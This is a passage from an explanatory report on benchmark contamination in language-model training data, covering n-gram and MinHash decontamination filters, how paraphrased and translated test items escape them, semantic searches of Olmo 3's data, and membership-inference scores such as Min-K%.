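Developers also remove near-copies within the corpus itself, such as a news story that many sites have reprinted. For this they usually compare the full sets of n-grams in two documents. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct n-grams the documents share, divided by the number that occur in either:

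J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A large corpus has too many pairs of documents to compute this for each one, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into a fixed but random-looking number, and the developer keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every distinct n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents' minimums match exactly when that n-gram appears in both, so the probability of a match is J. With k different hash functions, the fraction of minimums that match estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k).

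*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which builds a corpus of Somali web text, applies 64 hash functions to 3-word runs. At J = 0.5, the similarity estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. To avoid comparing every pair of documents, the pipeline splits the 64 minimum hash values into 16 bands of four and considers only pairs that match on at least one whole band. Two documents with similarity s have a 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶ chance of doing so, which is 64% for s = 0.5 and over 99.9% for s = 0.8. The pipeline then computes the exact similarity of the remaining pairs and treats those scoring 0.8 or more as duplicates.

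The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same threshold but splits text into runs of five characters. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also checks how many edits are needed to turn one text into the other.

Jaccard similarity works badly when a short item appears in a long document. A 1,000-word web page that quotes the baker item in full has 998 runs of three words, and only 29 of them come from the item. The similarity is 0.03, even though the copy is exact. This may be why none of the releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed reported using MinHash for decontamination.

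It makes more sense for post-training data, where a sample is often about as long as a benchmark item. The developers of the Beam model compared new post-training samples with a collection of earlier ones, using Jaccard similarity on runs of seven characters, partly to keep out evaluation items. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can all score low. The developers set the threshold for comparisons between training samples at 0.95, which is very strict for a text as short as the baker item. Changing one letter, to turn "makes" into "bakes", lowers the similarity to 0.91.

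### The rules applied to one item

Suppose a training text consists of the baker question with a small change. The table shows how much of the match each rule would still find. For Llama 2, each word counts as one token, and Jaccard similarity is calculated on runs of three words.

| Change to the item | GPT-3: 13-grams left (needs one) | PaLM: 8-grams left (needs 70%) | GPT-4: chance of a match | Llama 2: share of item matched | Jaccard similarity (needs 0.8) |
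|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "noon" → "midday" | 6 of 19 | 67% | 65% | over 90% | 0.81 |
| "makes" → "bakes", "each" → "every", "gives" → "donates" | 2 of 19 | 42% | 12% | about 80% | 0.53 |
| "quarters" → "fourths", "rest" → "remainder" | 0 of 19 | 33% | 0% | over 90% | 0.66 |
| Second sentence reordered, same words | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.41 |

PaLM's rule fails on the first row, because changing one word in the middle of the item breaks eight of its 24 runs of eight words. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) tried a version of this rule on training documents and found it so strict that very few were flagged, even with a much smaller n and a much lower threshold. Llama 2's rule was sensitive to its settings. In one comparison with n = 6, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% cut the share flagged from 76% to 43%.

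GPT-3's rule needs only one long enough run of unchanged words. It flags the second row because the three scattered changes happen to leave the last 14 words intact, but it misses the third row because the two changes there are more evenly spaced and leave no run long enough. Llama 2's rule tolerates changes only after a stretch of ten unchanged words. Both changes in the third row follow such a stretch, so the rule flags that row.

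This kind of tolerance also covers only substitutions. If someone inserts a word, every later word shifts by one place and no longer lines up with the original. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, varied the number of permitted mismatches from zero to five across 13 benchmarks. This hardly changed the ranking of items from most to least contaminated, and the rankings at zero and five mismatches had a rank correlation of at least 0.978. Singh and colleagues suspect that allowing for insertions and deletions would help more.

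### How many changes it takes

Changing one word breaks every n-gram that contains it, which is up to n of them. If k words change, they divide the item into at most k + 1 unbroken runs with L − k words between them. No n-gram survives if each run is shorter than n. The smallest number of changes that can achieve this is L/n, rounded down:

k = ⌊L/n⌋

Removing every 13-gram match from the 31-word baker item takes two word changes. Changing words 11 and 21 ("quarters" and "rest") leaves runs of 10, 9 and 10 words, so none of the original nineteen 13-grams remains. With n = 8, three changes are enough, leaving four runs of seven words. With n = 20, the length Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, one change in the middle is enough.

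Edits spaced to break every n-gram are the worst case for the filter. People who paraphrase a question don't normally space their changes this way, so a random model is more realistic. Suppose each word changes independently with probability p. A particular n-gram then survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the item keeps at least one n-gram is higher because it has many, but the increase is smaller than it would be if they were independent, since overlapping n-grams tend to survive or break together.

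| Share of words changed (p) | A given 13-gram survives | The baker item keeps at least one | A given 8-gram survives | The baker item keeps at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 67% | 43% | 97% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 25% | 17% | 74% |
| 30% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 41% |

When one word in five is changed, a 13-gram filter misses the baker item three times out of four. An 8-gram filter that requires only one match still finds it about three times out of four, but one that requires 70% of the 8-grams to match would nearly always miss it, because on average only 17% of them stay intact.

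Longer items are much easier to catch. At the same rate of change, a 200-word item would keep at least one 13-gram about 92% of the time. Short items are the most likely to be missed, and some are too short to contain a 13-gram. One MATH question, about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, has only nine words, so a 13-gram filter could not match even an exact copy unless the surrounding text matched too. Yang and colleagues found a reworded version in MATH's own training set that replaces "multiples of 11" with "divisible by 11" and shares no run of words with the original longer than "How many".

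### Reordering, translation and new numbers

The random model assumes that the words stay in order and only some of them change. Reordering violates this assumption. Take the second sentence of the baker item and rearrange it:

> A baker makes 48 rolls each morning. Before noon she sells three quarters of them and gives half of the rest to a shelter. How many rolls does she have left?

The new version keeps every word of the original but shares no 8-gram with it. The longest runs in common are the first and last sentences, at seven words each. Since every word remains, p = 0 and the model wrongly predicts that every n-gram survives. Separating two adjacent phrases breaks up to n − 1 n-grams, and changing a word breaks up to n.

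Real paraphrases combine substitution with reordering. Yang and colleagues kept much of the vocabulary when they reworded the GSM8K item about Janet's ducks, but the longest runs their version shares with the 52-word original are four words long, such as "muffins for her friends". Under the random model, a text that lost only a third of its words would usually share a longer run with the original.

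Translation changes almost every word and often the word order. The French version of the baker item shares only the number 48 with the English. A French n-gram can match an English one only where the text consists of names, numbers or formulas.

N-gram overlap has an additional weakness with code, because renaming a variable changes the text everywhere the variable appears. The benchmark solution to the list-flattening task in MBPP uses the variable `result_list` five times, so renaming it makes five changes to a short program.

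New numbers also break matches, and they tend to fall in the middle of a sentence. In *SoftMatcha 2*, a search of web text turned up a near-copy of a MATH item:

| MATH item | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|
| The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11. | The sum of two numbers is 139 while their difference is 19. |

Both then ask for the larger number, and in the corpus the solution follows immediately. They share at most six consecutive words, so an 8-gram test would find no match.

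### Why a smaller n does not solve the problem

Lowering n would catch more reworded items, because shorter n-grams are more likely to survive editing, but it would also produce more false matches. To catch the reworded duck problem, n would have to be four, and nearly any English question shares a four-word phrase with something in a corpus of trillions of words. When OpenAI's researchers checked how much of each benchmark had been in GPT-3's training data, they adjusted n to the benchmark but never went below eight words for ordinary text, because shorter runs produced spurious matches.

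A minimum match length of eight words can still be too short. Singh and colleagues found that mathematical word problems often match the corpus on phrases such as "to make every square inch of the", which have nothing to do with the problem. A rule that adds up all the matches in an item can then flag it as leaked because of a few stock phrases from unrelated documents. Meta saw the same risk with Llama 2 and repeated its analysis with minimum match lengths of up to 50 tokens.

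Multiple-choice questions cause false alarms for another reason. Yang and colleagues give a pair of MMLU questions on group theory, a branch of algebra. Each presents two statements and asks which are true, but the statements are different. One question is about groups whose order is the square of a prime, and the other is about groups of order 42. The options are the same in both:

- A. True, True
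- B. False, False
- C. True, False
- D. False, True

The run is 12 words long if the letters are counted, so a 10-gram test flags the pair as a match and a 13-gram test does not. Leaving out the options prevents this kind of false alarm, and *Infini-gram mini* searched only for the questions. But leaving them out also discards text that could help tell two similar questions apart. OpenAI left the answers, and sometimes the options, out of its GPT-4 check and warned that this might increase false positives.

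Longer matches don't guarantee a real leak either. DROP is a reading-comprehension benchmark that gives the model a passage and asks questions about it. More than 90% of its items shared a 13-gram with GPT-3's training data. But every matching document OpenAI checked contained only the passage, which the model is given during the test anyway, and not the questions or answers.

Singh and colleagues tried to find the best compromise. They had no list of truly contaminated items to check each rule against, so they estimated how much contamination had helped a model by subtracting its score on the items that were clean under the rule from its score on the whole benchmark. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, 34% of items had some match at n = 10 and 68% at n = 8. Counting the extra items as contaminated also increased the estimated gain, which suggests that many of them were contaminated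 and that the longer n-grams had missed them. The pattern held for most of the benchmarks, and they recommend n = 8.

They also found that counting only the longest match in each item worked better than adding up all the matches. It gave a statistically significant gain for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. Counting one match avoids most of the problems that scattered stock phrases cause.

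The method is a sensible way to compare rules, but string matching cannot find paraphrases, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. An item that the model saw only in reworded form therefore stays in the "clean" group. If seeing that version helped the model, the clean score goes up and the estimated gain shrinks. The estimate is also a correlation, so if items that match the web are easier, as they may be, a rule can look good because it picks out easy questions.

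Another option is to keep the runs fairly long but let similar words match, as the tool in *SoftMatcha 2* does by using numerical representations of words to judge how close they are in meaning. In a search for 2,564 benchmark items, it flagged 36 that exact matching had missed, and manual inspection confirmed 29 of them. Many differed only by a small change, such as an added comma or a different number. The tool still compares text word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." to "United States", let alone recognise a completely rewritten sentence.

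### A test on reworded benchmark items

Yang and colleagues measured the failure directly. For each of three MMLU subjects they assembled 200 pairs of questions. Half the pairs were random, and the other half consisted of an original question and a copy, which could be exact, reworded in English or translated into Chinese. A 10-gram test then had to say which pairs matched. These are its F1 scores:

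| Subject | Exact copy | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 0.926 | 0 | 0 |
| Sociology | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| US history | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |

An F1 of 0 means the test found none of the reworded or translated copies. Random guessing would have scored 0.5. On HumanEval, the test again scored an F1 of 1 for exact copies and 0 for programs rewritten in Python or translated into C or JavaScript.

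The scores below 1 for exact copies come from false alarms. If the test caught all 100 exact copies, as it should have, an F1 of 0.926 corresponds to 16 false alarms among the 100 random algebra pairs, and 0.816 to 45 among the history pairs. So at n = 10 the test was already flagging unrelated questions while missing every reworded one, and no single value of n could have fixed both errors.

The zeros partly result from the experiment's design, however. While creating the reworded items, Yang and colleagues screened them with a detector such as n-gram overlap and kept only those it didn't flag. The experiment therefore shows that rewordings with no 10-gram in common with the original are easy to produce, even for a whole benchmark, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would escape detection. Some would be caught, such as the baker item with three words swapped, which still shares two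 13-grams with the original.

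## What string filters leave in real training data

Yang and colleagues wrote their rewordings to get past the filters, so their experiment could not show how many reworded items ordinary training data contains. Measuring that requires an open corpus and a way to search it by meaning instead of wording. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 this way, since the model's maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data from every stage of training.

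### Searching Olmo 3 by meaning

The search took in a small sample of the two largest datasets and all of the three smaller ones.

| Stage of training | Size of dataset | Share searched |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 TB | 1% |
| Midtraining | 250 GB | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 3.08 GB | All |
| Training on preferences between answers | 811 MB | All |
| Reinforcement learning | 483 MB | All |

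Midtraining is a shorter stage after pretraining, on more carefully chosen text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and gets a reward if its answer is right.

Spiesberger and colleagues cut the texts into chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens and used an embedding model to turn each chunk and each benchmark item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They ranked the chunks for each item by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For each item, they took either the closest 100 or a random 100 of the top 0.1% of matches in each dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash language model to judge whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the ones Flash accepted.

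They used this procedure on two coding benchmarks. In the revised version of the paper, 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems and all of the MBPP tasks had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. The first version gave 77.5% for CodeForces, rounded to 78% in its abstract, and an appendix to the revised version still has the old figure.

Both results depend on how many candidates the judge checks. If it checks only the closest match, coverage drops to 28% for CodeForces and 90% for MBPP. Checking more candidates turns up more real duplicates but also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in 100 would report a false duplicate for 63% of items after checking 100 unrelated candidates for each. The second check reduces this risk, and the risk hardly matters for MBPP because about 40 of every 100 randomly drawn candidates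 were duplicates. The CodeForces result has less evidence behind it, since the search confirmed 1,150 pairs for about 355 problems, or roughly three each.

The unsearched data probably matters more than the judge's mistakes. A CodeForces problem with no duplicate in 1% of the pretraining data may well have one in the other 99%, so Spiesberger and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

Not every benchmark has duplicates in the corpus. The closest matches for the MuSR murder mysteries had a similarity of only about 0.40, and none was a duplicate. People are unlikely to reproduce such a long, machine-generated mystery by chance, but they are more likely to reproduce a short programming exercise.

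### What the published filters would have removed

The revised paper also tests developers' published decontamination filters on the confirmed duplicate pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs for either benchmark. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The combined CodeForces figure is well above the best single one, so different filters must have caught different pairs, but a developer who ran them all would still have kept about nine in ten CodeForces pairs.

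The kinds of duplicate in the corpus explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,350 confirmed pairs into seven kinds.

| Kind of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
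| Complementary problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

CodeForces has seven times MBPP's share of near-verbatim copies, which string matching is most likely to catch. Its problems are also long, so a reworded copy is more likely to keep a matching run of words. MBPP tasks are often a single sentence, too short to contain a 13-gram. One reads "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", and its duplicate in Olmo 3's data is a short C function with no task description.

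Even near-verbatim copies can get past string filters. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. A text in the fine-tuning data keeps the names, rules and numerical limits but rearranges them under headings. Ignoring punctuation and mathematical symbols, the longest run the two texts share is 12 words, one word too short for a 13-gram filter to catch. A 10-gram filter would flag the pair, but it would also flag many unrelated problems, because one of the matching runs is "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 5000", and CodeForces problems often contain sentences like this.

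The removal rates also depend on what counts as a duplicate. More than half of the pairs for each benchmark are different problems that share an algorithm or a solution, which n-gram filters aren't designed to find. The first four rows of the table, which cover near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations, make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. If the filters removed only pairs of these kinds, and the replay covered the same mix, they caught about 40% of such pairs for CodeForces and 2% for MBPP. Counting the other pairs as duplicates therefore makes the filters look much worse on CodeForces but barely changes the result for MBPP.

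Counting only the four narrower kinds would also lower the prevalence figure. They account for about 312 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs. Even if each of those pairs belonged to a different problem, they would cover 67% of the benchmark instead of 76%, and the true share is lower because some problems surely have several.

Some pairs look doubtful even under the broad definition. One CodeForces problem asks how many pairs of positions in a permutation meet a divisibility condition. It is the "hard version" of an easier problem, differing only in that it allows lists of up to 500,000 numbers, which calls for a faster program. Spiesberger and colleagues' pipeline matched it with a more general training problem that allows at most 100,000 numbers, so a program fast enough for the training problem might be too slow for the test problem.

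A duplicate may not contain a correct solution either. The C function for the volume of a sphere computes 4/3 with integer division, which gives 1, so it returns the wrong volume. In the cake game, Bob is supposed to keep Alice's total as low as possible, but the solution in the training data has him choose moves that raise it. Such duplicates still count towards the prevalence figures, though they may barely raise a model's score.

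The replay makes the filters look weaker than they are because the Olmo team had already run an n-gram filter on its midtraining data. Any copies that filter removed were already gone, so the figures measure what other string filters would add on a partly cleaned corpus. On raw web text, the same rules would have more easy copies to catch.

### The ZebraLogic leak

Spiesberger and colleagues' search also found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles, with solutions, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. They checked the ten closest matches for each puzzle. The revised paper's main text gives the share as 70% of the benchmark, but its appendix shows that 49.5% is the figure for the whole benchmark and that the share reaches 70% only among puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger.

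This leak did not depend on paraphrase, so any of the n-gram rules would have matched these puzzles if someone had run it on that dataset with ZebraLogic on the list of benchmarks. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a new decontamination method introduced for the midtraining mix, several stages before the reinforcement learning data was used. The most likely explanation is a gap in coverage, which a better matching rule would not have closed.

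Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning and the second, of 4.5 points, to training on test puzzles. The second attribution is plausible but not certain, because reinforcement learning could also have improved the model's reasoning. Only a training run without the leaked puzzles would settle the question. The model did not memorise every leaked puzzle it saw, because it would then have scored at least 49.5%.

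### Other searches

*SoftMatcha 2* gives a more conservative estimate of what exact search misses. It searched FineWeb-Edu, 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web pages, for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. It flagged a question if at least 80% of all its runs of ten consecutive tokens had a match in the corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, or 13.2%. Allowing words of similar meaning to match added only 29 that held up on inspection: 18 slightly reworded versions of the question and 11 with different numbers.

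Like exact matching, this search misses full paraphrases, so the result is best read as a count of lightly edited copies. The developers inspected only the items that exact matching had missed, so some of the 338 may be false alarms of the kinds that affect any string search.

The earliest large counts of reworded items come from 2023. Yang and colleagues used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each benchmark item and asked GPT-4 whether they were rewordings. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, they found the following:

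| Training data | Reworded HumanEval items | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | 14 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 13 | 7.9% |

They also found rewordings of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in MathInstruct, a fine-tuning set. For MMLU, they checked two datasets and found rewordings of only about 0.5% of the test questions in each.

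These datasets are now old, and developers may have cleaned later ones more thoroughly. The counts are probably too low even for these datasets, because for CodeAlpaca and one of the MMLU checks, GPT-4 compared each item with only the closest training text. In the later Olmo 3 search for CodeForces, checking 100 candidates instead of one nearly tripled the number of items found to have a duplicate.

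### How reworded items get into training data

Nobody has to leak a simple exercise for it to turn up twice. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca contains the same request in clumsier English. An MBPP task asks for a function that reverses only the vowels in a string. The match that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's pretraining data is a Java file whose header dates it to 2018, three years before MBPP came out, so it cannot be a copy of the benchmark. In the revised version of their paper, easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have a duplicate, as one would expect if people often arrive at the same simple problem independently. (The first version had found that difficulty made little difference.)

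Other duplicates are clearly derived from the original problem, including the cake game and one that keeps a character called Tina and her square grid of zeros and ones. But CodeForces problems come from public programming contests, so keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept them out of the corpus. By the criterion that Angulo and colleagues propose, these duplicates are not benchmark leaks, even though a model may have trained on the same problem it is later tested on.

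Teaching material contains the answers to many factual questions. One MMLU item begins "The difference between dc and ac in electric circuits" and asks how charges flow in DC. *SoftMatcha 2* found the complete sentence in FineWeb-Edu, including the answer, "in one direction". The sentence reads like a physics textbook, and both the benchmark and the web page may have taken it from one.

Developers now produce many rewordings themselves, because rewritten text often makes better training data than the original. In the list of sources in *Olmo 3*, about 57% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix counts as synthetic, meaning that a language model or another program wrote or rewrote it. Several of the sources could turn a benchmark item into new words without anyone noticing:

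- For Reddit-to-Flashcards, GPT-4o mini rewrote forum posts and comments on academic subjects as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. If a post discusses an exam question that is also in a benchmark, the result may be a paraphrase with options attached.
- For CraneMath, a model rewrote mathematical web pages, which yielded 5.6 billion tokens.
- For CraneCode, a model rewrote Python programs twice, first for style and then for efficiency. A copied benchmark solution would come out with different variable names and perhaps a different method.

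A filter can still detect a word-for-word copy of a benchmark item if it runs before the text is reworded, but it may find no match if it runs only afterwards.

A fourth source, TinyMATH, shows how contamination can multiply. The Olmo team had a model write 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 problems in MATH's training set. Yang and colleagues had found that this training set, though legitimate to use, contains rewordings of 79 test problems. If each of the 79 matches a different training problem, about 7,900 of the new problems are variations on a test question.

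In a trial run, TinyMATH raised Olmo 3's score on MATH by 13.2 points. The 79 leaked problems are 1.6% of the test, so they could directly account for only a small part of this gain. The rest must come from practice on similar problems or from learning what MATH problems are like.

Translation also hides benchmark items from string filters. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages by translating English documents, including pages on education, mathematics and question answering. It prompted the translating model to preserve facts and formulas, and it discarded poor translations. Any benchmark item in the English documents would therefore become a faithful translation that shares almost no n-grams with the original. NVIDIA trained its own model on only a small selection of this text but is releasing all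 of it for other developers.

Spiesberger and colleagues expect deliberate rewriting of this kind to be more common in large companies' private corpora than in Olmo 3's pretraining data. If they are right, their prevalence figures are too low for commercial models, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

### What developers filter for now

String matching is still the standard, according to Spiesberger and colleagues' survey of published methods. Anthropic combined its 20-gram search with searches for exact matches and matching substrings for Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek used 10-grams for R1. Olmo 3's filter runs further steps only if its n-gram search finds a match, so a paraphrase that shares no n-gram never reaches them. Developers often don't describe decontamination for newer releases, or they refer readers to the report on an earlier model.

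*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says n-grams are preferred because they are simple and can handle very large datasets. It considers hybrid methods promising, such as an n-gram filter combined with a check for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The added check can reduce false alarms, but if it is applied only to texts that already matched on n-grams, it cannot recover paraphrases that the n-gram filter missed.

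Some developers, including those of GPT-4 and Beam, acknowledge that their filters miss altered copies. Others claim more than a string filter can support. *FLUX* (2026), which presents a pretraining corpus, used the Olmo team's n-gram tool to check about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. The tool flagged 243 documents. The paper calls this rate negligible and describes the remaining data as "contamination-free".

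The share of documents is also the wrong measure, because one document can contain several test questions. Of the 243 documents, 117 matched MMLU, and together they contained material from 322 MMLU questions. The MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, so if all 322 belong to it, string matching found material from 2.3% of the test. The filter removed those documents, but its results don't show how many reworded questions remain.

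Google has not described its meaning-based check for Gemini 2.5, but a few other developers have given details of theirs. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes a two-stage filter. The first stage looks for exact matches and shared 8-grams. The second embeds every text in the post-training data and searches the embeddings using each benchmark item as a query, with the stated aim of finding paraphrases.

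NVIDIA's method for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is closer to the one Spiesberger and colleagues used for research. Two similarity measures select candidate pairs, and a language model then checks them for paraphrases and for training texts that give away how to solve a benchmark item. About 3% of the pairs it checked were severe cases. Because these pairs were already selected for similarity, the 3% does not show what share of the training data or of any benchmark was affected.

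Both of these filters are used in post-training, where there is far less text to search. Olmo 3's three post-training datasets total about 4.4 GB, compared with 6 TB for pretraining. The mid-training survey calls the computation needed to compare embeddings "prohibitive" for very large datasets, which seems too strong for a large developer. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their texts in about two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They report a total of around 260 GB, but the samples they list add up to only about 67 GB. Even if the smaller figure is correct, 1,000 H100s could embed all 6 TB in about a day and a half.

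## What loss, perplexity and related scores measure

N-gram filters and embedding searches both need the training data. Without it, testers look for the rise in probability that training gives to a text's tokens. If some of that rise lasts until the end of training, the text has a lower loss than it would have had if the model had never seen it. Measuring the loss for an unseen text would require training another model without it, and most proposed scores are different ways of estimating that loss.

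### Correcting for easy text

The plain loss threshold makes no guess at all. It compares the loss of a text x under a model M with the same cut-off γ for every text:

L(x; M) < γ

Later work traces this rule to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), which studied how overfitting reveals what a model was trained on. A model overfits if it does better on its training data than on new data. The paper found that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but not necessary for it.

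A fixed threshold doesn't account for differences in difficulty between texts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) generated 200,000 texts with GPT-2, ranked them by perplexity and inspected some of those with the lowest scores. Only 9% of the inspected texts were memorised, including the whole of a common software licence. Many others were repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over.

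One remedy is to measure the same text with a second model R, the reference model, and subtract:

L(x; M) − L(x; R)

Subtracting model R's loss from model M's gives the logarithm of the ratio of M's perplexity to R's. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* divided one loss by the other instead. An easy text has a low loss under both models, so the difference is small. If M has a loss of 1.2 and R has a loss of 2.0, the difference is −0.8, and M's perplexity is 45% of R's.

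The reference model has to be good at this kind of text without having seen this particular text, and such a model is hard to find. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that most of the reference models they tried worked poorly. They point out that developers all collect the same public web, so a reference model has probably trained on much of the same data as the model being tested.

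A cheaper substitute for the second model is zlib, a standard compression program:

L(x; M) / zlib(x)

Here zlib(x) is the size of the text after compression. Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, which raises its score and stops it from looking memorised. But zlib only detects repeated strings, so its compressed size doesn't reflect that "left?" is a likely word after "does she have". The score also depends on length, because the loss is an average per token while the compressed size is a total. This did not matter for the GPT-2 texts, which were all 256 tokens long, but benchmark items vary in length.

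Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, compare a text with slightly altered copies of itself, which they call neighbours:

L(x; M) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ; M)

Another language model, BERT, produces the neighbours x̃₁ to x̃ₙ by replacing one word with a word that fits the context. "A baker bakes 48 rolls each morning" would be a neighbour of the baker item's first sentence. A model trained on neither version should assign them about the same probability, so a much lower loss on the original suggests the model trained on it. The score needs no reference model, but with 100 neighbours it takes about 100 times as much computing. It also works only if training on the original lowers the loss on the original more than it lowers the loss on the neighbours.

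Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on three collections of text. For each score, they measured the share of training texts it correctly flagged when it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts. Random guessing would flag 1% of the training texts at that setting.

| Score | News summaries | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
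| Reference: trained on related text (better of two) | 4.9% | 6.6% | not tested |
| Reference: trained on other text from the same source | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Neighbours | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The ideal reference model performs far better than the other methods, but training one requires text from the same source as the private data. Without such text, the neighbour score performs best, though it still misses more than nine in ten training texts. Training texts are also easier to detect after fine-tuning on a small collection than after pretraining, where each text is a far smaller part of the data.

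### Looking only at the least likely tokens

Averaging over all the tokens in a text gives a lot of weight to words that any model would predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed ignoring them. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens:

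Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over the tokens in S

where S is the set of those tokens and |S| is how many there are. A higher score, meaning one closer to zero, suggests that the model has seen the text. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 on one model and settled on 20.

The example below uses invented probabilities for the end of the baker item's second sentence, and treats each word and the full stop as one token. In this example, training on the item raises the probability of only two tokens, the ones that were least likely before training.

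| Token | Before training on the item | After |
|---|---|---|
| and | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| gives | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| half | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| rest | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| shelter | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.5 |

- Before training, the ten logarithms add up to −12.48, so the loss is 1.248. The two least likely tokens are "gives" (−2.773) and "shelter" (−2.079), so Min-20% is −2.426.
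- After training, the logarithms add up to −9.70, so the loss is 0.970. The least likely tokens now all have a probability of 0.25, so Min-20% is −1.386.

The loss changes by 0.28 and Min-20% by 1.04. The bigger change is useful only if Min-20% does not also vary much more between unseen texts, and an average of two tokens normally varies more than an average of ten.

Min-K% is also unreliable for a text that contains no surprising words. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.287 each would have the same loss as the list before training, 1.248, but their Min-20% would be −1.248. That is higher than the baker item's score after training, even if the model had never seen the text. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts that consist of common words.

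Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, tried to fix this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position. They replace the log-probability of each token with

z = (log p(token | preceding tokens) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average log-probability of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation. They then average the lowest k% of these values. Their argument is that training tends to make the actual next token more likely than its competitors, even where the text is so hard to predict that its probability stays low.

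They illustrate this with a vocabulary of ten tokens and two positions where the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. Plain Min-K% gives both positions the same score. To put numbers on the example, suppose the other nine tokens at the first position share the remaining 0.8 equally. The actual token is then the most probable one, and z is 2. If one competitor at the second position has a probability of 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each, the actual token is far less probable than that competitor, and z is −0.57.

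Calculating μ and σ requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* points out that closed models do not provide these probabilities.

### Asking the model to complete an item

Completion tests ask the model to continue an item from its opening. They need only the model's output text, so they also work on closed models. They are a stricter test of memory than a low loss, because the model has to produce the right token at every step. But a model can also complete an item correctly because the ending is obvious.

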